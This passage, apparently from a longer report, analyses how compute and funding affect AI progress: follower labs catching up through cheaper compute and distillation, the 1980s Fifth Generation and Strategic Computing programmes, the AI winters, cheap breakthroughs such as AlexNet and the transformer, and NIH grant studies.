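
compute needed to follow = compute needed to lead / g^(lag in years)

A follower seven months behind the leader needs about half of the leader's training compute if g is 3, and about a quarter if g is 10. At MIRI's catch-up rates of 16 to 60, which are the right ones to use for a follower, it needs between a fifth and an eleventh. Better and cheaper chips reduce the follower's costs further.

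Followers also need fewer experiments, and experiments use most of a leading lab's research compute. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, other labs knew they were worth trying. Chinese researchers also publish a great deal, including 41% of top papers according to Caixin Global, so labs everywhere learn from them too.

A more direct route is to learn from another lab's model. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation. Distillation may be one reason Kimi K3 is weak at attacking software, since the public versions of American models have safeguards against such requests, which leaves fewer answers to copy. The American coding company Cursor also built its Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so it did not have to pay for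 pre-training a model of its own.

Epoch AI separates two effects of a more efficient method: more developers can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and the developer with the most compute can go further than before (the performance effect). Distillation mostly has an access effect. The main innovations in V3, such as a more efficient way for the model to keep track of earlier text, should also work in much larger models, so American labs could use them to get more out of their own chips. Epoch AI therefore predicted in early 2025 that DeepSeek's methods would raise spending on compute, and the prediction has held so far.

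Following the leader also gets more expensive over time, because in the formula a follower must increase its compute as fast as the leader does to keep the same lag. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and is the first open-weight model larger than the original GPT-4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they have much less revenue to pay for the next increase in compute.

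### Every leader is a very large spender

None of these cases involves a small lab at the frontier. Thirteen models set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one, and each of these labs had access to about a million H100-equivalents or more by the end of 2025. American developers have made every record-setting model since 2023. The Navier–Stokes proof and the faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths also came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic spent less than OpenAI, but its compute bill for 2025 was still more than a thousand times the reported cost of training V3.

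Some labs are still far from the frontier despite the availability of low-cost methods and open models. The French company Mistral had access to the same papers and downloadable Chinese models as everyone else, but its Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, scored 142.5 on the ECI, about the level OpenAI's o1 had reached 16 months earlier.

Large spending therefore seems necessary for leading, although it does not determine which of the large spenders leads. Meta, xAI and Google all spent heavily and still trailed in the summer of 2026. Amazon spent more on capital equipment in 2025 than any of them, mostly for its cloud customers and its shops. Raschka found that Amazon's own open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind when it was released, further than DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K3 had been.

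Comparisons between labs also miss part of what frontier spending achieves. When a method that OpenAI paid to discover reaches Moonshot within months, both labs' models improve and the gap between them shrinks. The spending has sped up progress across the field, but anyone who looked only at the gap would conclude that OpenAI had gained almost nothing from it. If the leaders spent less, the followers would have less to copy, and China could remain six months behind while both countries progressed more slowly.

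## Earlier rises and falls in research funding and what came of them

Past booms and cuts give some idea of how AI research as a whole responds to changes in funding, which comparisons of rival labs cannot show. AI had two earlier booms, and each ended in funding cuts that researchers call an AI winter. In other sciences, funding rules have sometimes created conditions close to an experiment, which provide stronger evidence about the effects of funding.

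### Two large programmes of the 1980s

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to overtake Western computing. Programmers would write facts and rules as statements of logic, and a machine with many processors would reason from them. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* describes a plan for software that would work out what users wanted and then do it.

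The project cost a little under 57 billion yen. The New York Times article that Watkins reproduces gives the cost as $400 million, while *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) gives $500 million. Exchange rates could explain much of the difference, because the yen roughly doubled in value against the dollar between 1982 and 1992. According to the National Academies, more than 100 researchers worked at the project's institute, on loan from national laboratories and companies such as Fujitsu.

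The project built five working parallel computers and a good deal of software, but Japan's computer industry did not want them. In 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, Stevens's evaluation from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, concluded that the special hardware had no performance advantage over general-purpose machines. Each year the project spent less than 1% of what Japan's electronics industry spent on research. Ordinary processors had a much larger market to pay for their improvement, and they overtook the project's machines before the project ended.

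The plan also made it hard to change course. Warren argues in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance, with fixed phases, milestones and hardware. The project's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project* says in effect that planners settled the details of each stage only after the previous one. That left room for adjustments, but the project kept to logic programming and special hardware for the whole decade.

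The project trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands, and gave research on logic programming a large boost. Odagiri (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, considers the spread of knowledge its most important achievement but doubts that the project is a model for later ones. Stevens argues that the risk was justified because only Japan was willing to pay to find out whether the approach worked. The answer was negative, which has some value, though far less than the project's sponsors had hoped for.

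Japan's Fifth Generation project probably led to more AI funding abroad than it spent at home. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford researcher whose work had partly inspired the project, praised the plan in Tokyo in 1981 and then toured American universities warning of the threat it posed. According to Garvey, Britain followed with a $500 million programme and Europe with one worth $1.5 billion over five years. Treleaven says in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the project's main effect outside Japan was to change how governments organised the research they sponsored.

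The American government responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) puts its cost from 1983 to 1993 at $1,000,417,775.68. DARPA wanted machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a person. It planned the work as a pyramid, in which better chips would make faster computers possible, faster computers would run better AI software, and the software would control three military applications.

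| Part of the programme | Outcome by the end or soon after |
|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicle for the Army | DARPA cancelled it, but related research continued at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Assistant for Air Force pilots | DARPA cancelled it after it had produced some useful components |
| Battle management for the Navy | Two systems went into use for planning and analysis |
| Speech recognition | Met or exceeded the goals of 1983 |
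| Expert systems, which apply rules taken from specialists | Worked for particular tasks, but no general-purpose version emerged |
| Computer vision | Could not reliably turn camera data into a coherent picture |
| Computers with thousands of processors | Worked, but were very hard to program |

Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed because its parts did not connect. Processing speed rose enormously, but nobody found AI software general enough to make use of it. Progress required both, so the lack of software limited what the programme could achieve. DARPA also tried at least eight management schemes in ten years, and budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 interrupted the work. By the early 1990s the money was going into fast computers for scientific calculation, and machine intelligence was no longer the goal.

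Federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). By 1988, applied work received 69% of the money, up from 58%, although the field still needed a basic method that nobody had yet found.

How badly the initiative did depends on the measure used. Supporters say that one logistics program, used in the 1991 Gulf War, repaid everything the initiative had spent on AI. *Computer technology*, a 2003 review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, calls it misleading to label the initiative a failure but notes that it had few civilian spin-offs. About 90% of the machines from Thinking Machines, the best-known maker of the new parallel computers, went to federal agencies or defence contractors, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*,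 points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no funding.

These programmes are weak evidence that today's spending will fail. In the 1980s nobody had measured how AI performance responds to computing power, whereas labs now have scaling laws to guide them. The programmes are more relevant to abilities that scaling may not supply, such as human-like generalisation, which Sutskever thinks will take new ideas. If he is right, spending more on the current method could again bring progress elsewhere without supplying the missing ability.

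### What survived the AI winters

The first AI winter came in the 1970s. The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field at the request of Britain's Science Research Council and reported in 1973 that no part of it had produced the impact its researchers had promised. The British government then stopped supporting AI research at most universities. In the United States, the report led the Defense Department to review DARPA's AI programme, and DARPA moved money from robotics to projects with a clearer military use.

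Accounts of the American cuts differ. Garvey quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who remembered contracts of $2 million a year shrinking to almost nothing. The National Research Council found that DARPA's funding for the three leading university centres hardly fell, although the agency asked for more reports and more tangible results. Both accounts can be true if DARPA cut some projects severely and kept others. So the first winter was probably harsher in Britain than in the United States, and probably a poor test of what happens when funding disappears everywhere.

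Speech recognition shows that research can continue after its main funder withdraws. In 1971 DARPA began spending $3 million a year on systems that could understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. One system from Carnegie Mellon came close to the goals and may have exceeded them, but researchers disagreed about the tests, and DARPA ended the programme after five years. IBM continued its speech research, and James and Janet Baker, who had worked on speech at Carnegie Mellon, joined the company before founding their own, Dragon Systems. DARPA became a large funder again in 1984.

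The Bakers' method relied on statistics, such as the probability that two or three particular words would follow one another. Modern language models do the same task on a much larger scale when they predict the next token. At IBM the Bakers' program took about an hour to decode one sentence, so it needed much faster computers to be usable. Dragon began selling a program for continuous dictation in 1997, 26 years after DARPA's first grants. More money in 1976 might have kept more people working on the problem, but it could hardly have produced desktop computers as fast as those of 1997.

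The second AI winter followed the boom in expert systems. Companies bought expensive computers designed for Lisp, then the main programming language of AI, until ordinary workstations became good enough to replace them. Many expert systems also stopped working well when the knowledge or practice in their field changed. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

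Companies kept using AI despite the funding cuts. The United States granted about 100 AI-related patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996, though changes in the rules on patenting algorithms account for some of the increase. By 1997 more than 12,000 expert systems were in use. The funding cuts were therefore steeper than any decline in use, because firms could keep applying methods researchers had already developed.

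Research on neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, continued on modest funding. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun's team developed networks that read handwritten numbers, and banks were using them to process cheques by the late 1990s. From 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a small group of researchers led by Geoffrey Hinton. The group's budget was far smaller than Strategic Computing's, yet deep learning, the basis of today's AI, came largely from its members.

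### Cheap advances with expensive sequels

Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that convinced most of the field that the approach worked. It learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs to identify the objects in them. Krizhevsky trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia gaming cards, which sold for about $500 each. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right answer for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

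That result was cheap because others had already paid for the chips and data it relied on. Sales to video game players had financed the development of Nvidia's chips. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had spent years assembling ImageNet, using tens of thousands of online workers to label the pictures. AlphaFold later benefited in the same way from publicly funded protein data.

Strategic Computing could not have produced AlexNet even if its managers had backed neural networks. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations. The machine DARPA had in mind in 1983 would have carried out ten billion instructions a second, so at one operation per instruction, the training run would have taken more than a year and a half. DARPA later set a target of a trillion operations a second by 1996, which is about the rate Krizhevsky's two gaming cards achieved when training AlexNet.

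The transformer was cheap to train as well. Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), where they used it for translation. Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight Nvidia chips:

8 chips × 84 hours = 672 chip-hours

The transformer's final training run would cost about $1,340 at $2 per chip-hour, the rent DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. That excludes the researchers' salaries and all the earlier trials, so Google spent a good deal more to develop the transformer.

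Getting the most out of these ideas was far more expensive. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold in the less than six years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go. Vaswani and his colleagues estimated that their larger translation model took 2.3 × 10^19 operations to train. xAI's Grok 3 took about 15 million times as many. In 2023 Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, about 75,000 times the price of the translation model's final run.

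Part of this spending followed from the transformer's design, since Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run. Only a rich lab could find out how much the transformer would improve with larger runs, even though a poorly funded group could have invented it.

The cost of a successful project is also a poor guide to how much funding the search for it needed. People remember AlexNet because it worked, while many other graduate projects of that period cost as much and led nowhere. To use invented numbers, if one project in 10,000 succeeds and each costs $200,000 in salaries and equipment, a breakthrough costs $2 billion on average, even though the successful project itself cost only $200,000.

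### The fall of 2021 to 2023

Corporate AI investment fell 44% from 2021 to 2023, but most of the drop was in takeovers, according to figures from Stanford HAI. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 during the slump is therefore weak evidence that money matters little.

| Type of investment | 2021 ($ billion) | 2023 ($ billion) | Change ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers and acquisitions | 175.4 | 82.3 | −93.1 |
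| Private investment | 145.4 | 104.3 | −41.1 |
| Minority stakes and public offerings | 40.0 | 14.4 | −25.6 |
| Total | 360.7 | 201.0 | −159.7 |

Private investment fell by 28%, much less than the total. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and investors withdrew from risky companies in general, including start-ups of all kinds, but not from the frontier labs.

Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index reported that private investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to about $25 billion. OpenAI expected to spend about $416 million on computing and data in 2022, according to figures Fortune published in January 2023. That was less than 0.2% of that year's corporate investment in AI, so doubling or halving it would not have visibly changed the total.

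The timing is also misleading, because money from before the fall paid for much of the research behind both products. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and more in 2021. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. A cut in the labs' research budgets in 2022 would have affected mainly the models of 2023 and later. No such cut happened, so we can't use this period to judge what a fall in research funding does to AI.

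### Grants that came close to an experiment

Funders try to support the best projects, so funded research would usually do better than unfunded research even if the money made no difference. Economists therefore look for cases where funding depended on luck or on a rule unrelated to the quality of the project. The best examples come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research.

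*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat, uses a quirk of NIH rules. A committee for each scientific field scores applications, and the NIH uses the scores to rank them within each committee. Institutes for different diseases then fund their assigned applications in order of rank until the money runs out. An application's rank depends partly on the other applications its committee scored, so two areas with equally good applications near the cut-off can receive different amounts of money.

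Azoulay and colleagues compared research areas that received different amounts of NIH funding and traced the resulting papers to patents that cited them. An extra $10 million of funding led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. More than half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

This is good evidence that funding causes inventions, including inventions by people who never received the money. The same surely happens in AI, where rivals copy a lab's methods within months. But the exact number does not apply to AI. A patent is a much smaller advance than a breakthrough, and NIH researchers publish most of what they find, while frontier labs now keep most of their methods secret. An extra $10 million also makes more difference to a university department than to a company that spends billions on compute.

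In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren studied how winning a grant affects a researcher's output. They compared NIH applicants who scored just above and just below the funding cut-off, two groups that should have been about equally good. A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to roughly one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

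Applicants who were turned down kept working, which may be why the return seems so low. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that many found money elsewhere, so their comparison measures how much more a grant helped than the next-best source of funding. Azoulay and colleagues counted results across a whole research area, which comes closer to measuring the effect of more total funding.

Similarly, if one investor turns down a promising AI lab, another will often fund it, and the lab's progress will hardly change. This does not mean that all investors could leave without doing much harm. In a study of NIH fellowships for recent PhDs, Jacob and Lefgren found that an award also led to about one extra publication in five years, but for these younger scientists that was an increase of about 20%. Funding may therefore help researchers more when they have fewer other sources of money, which in AI would mean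 small academic groups more than frontier labs.

In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens examined how changes in the research budgets of five US agencies since the Second World War affected national productivity. They focused on large changes that Congress had not made in response to the state of the economy. More money for civilian research led first to more innovation, measured by patents and other indicators, and then to higher business productivity, with much of the gain arriving after roughly a decade.

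Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that an extra dollar of publicly funded research capital adds about $1.50 to $3 to yearly output, a return of 150 to 300%. They credited government research with about a quarter of the growth in business productivity since World War II. A later revision lowered the estimated return to 140 to 210%. Even the lower estimate is very high, and it is consistent with the finding that ideas get harder to find, because research can repay its cost even when a field needs ever more of it.

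The study found no comparable gain from defence research. Strategic Computing was a defence programme, and its small civilian benefits are consistent with that result. But military research has other purposes, and some of its benefits, such as the internet, arrived so late that a study of this kind might miss them.

The study supports the view that research funding pays off for society, but it offers little guidance on how fast AI will improve. Much of the public money it covers went to basic science that companies would not finance because they could not keep the benefits for themselves. Frontier labs spend private money on models they can sell within months, and they probably duplicate more of each other's work. The return on their next billion dollars could be far lower than the return on public science, even if the models appear much sooner.

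### The doubling of the NIH budget

The NIH also went through something like a boom and a sudden halt. Congress doubled its budget from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, an increase of about 15% a year. Research prices rose by nearly a fifth over those years, partly for the reason Goolsbee gives, so the 2003 budget bought about 70% more research than the 1998 budget. After 2003 the budget grew more slowly than prices.

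| Year | Applications for research grants | Grants awarded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | about 24,000 | about 7,500 | 31% |
| 2003 | about 35,000 | about 10,400 | 30% |
| 2006 | about 46,000 | about 9,100 | 20% |

Once the NIH budget stopped growing, scientists had a worse chance of winning a grant than before it doubled, although the agency was still awarding about a fifth more grants than in 1998. Universities had responded to the boom by building laboratories and taking on more researchers, who needed their own grants a few years later, so applications kept rising after the growth ended. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen took this as a warning against raising budgets quickly without a plan for what follows.

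Grants that last several years make a halt in budget growth worse. Suppose every grant is paid in equal installments over four years, and a budget growing by 15% a year levels off at $100 million.

| | Payments on earlier grants ($ million) | Left for new grants ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Last year of growth | 70 | 30 |
| First year without growth | 80 | 20 |

Money for new projects falls by a third in one year, although the total budget has not fallen. Young scientists suffer most because they have no earlier grants to support them.

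The doubling's effect on discoveries is harder to judge. In 2007 the biophysicist Frederick Sachs found no visible acceleration in the number of American biomedical papers, but paper counts are a crude measure, and four years after the doubling was early to look. Evidence from Azoulay and colleagues suggests that the extra grants did lead to inventions. A slower increase to the same level might have produced as much with less waste, but nobody has been able to test that.

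AI labs have grown far faster than the NIH did, so they have had even less time to train people and find good uses for the money. They have also made longer commitments. If Anthropic's funding stopped growing while the payments on its compute contracts kept rising, it would have to cut whatever it could still change, such as new hires and data. Unlike the biologists of 2004, though, the labs would still have their contracted computing capacity, and could use more of it for research if customers did not need it.
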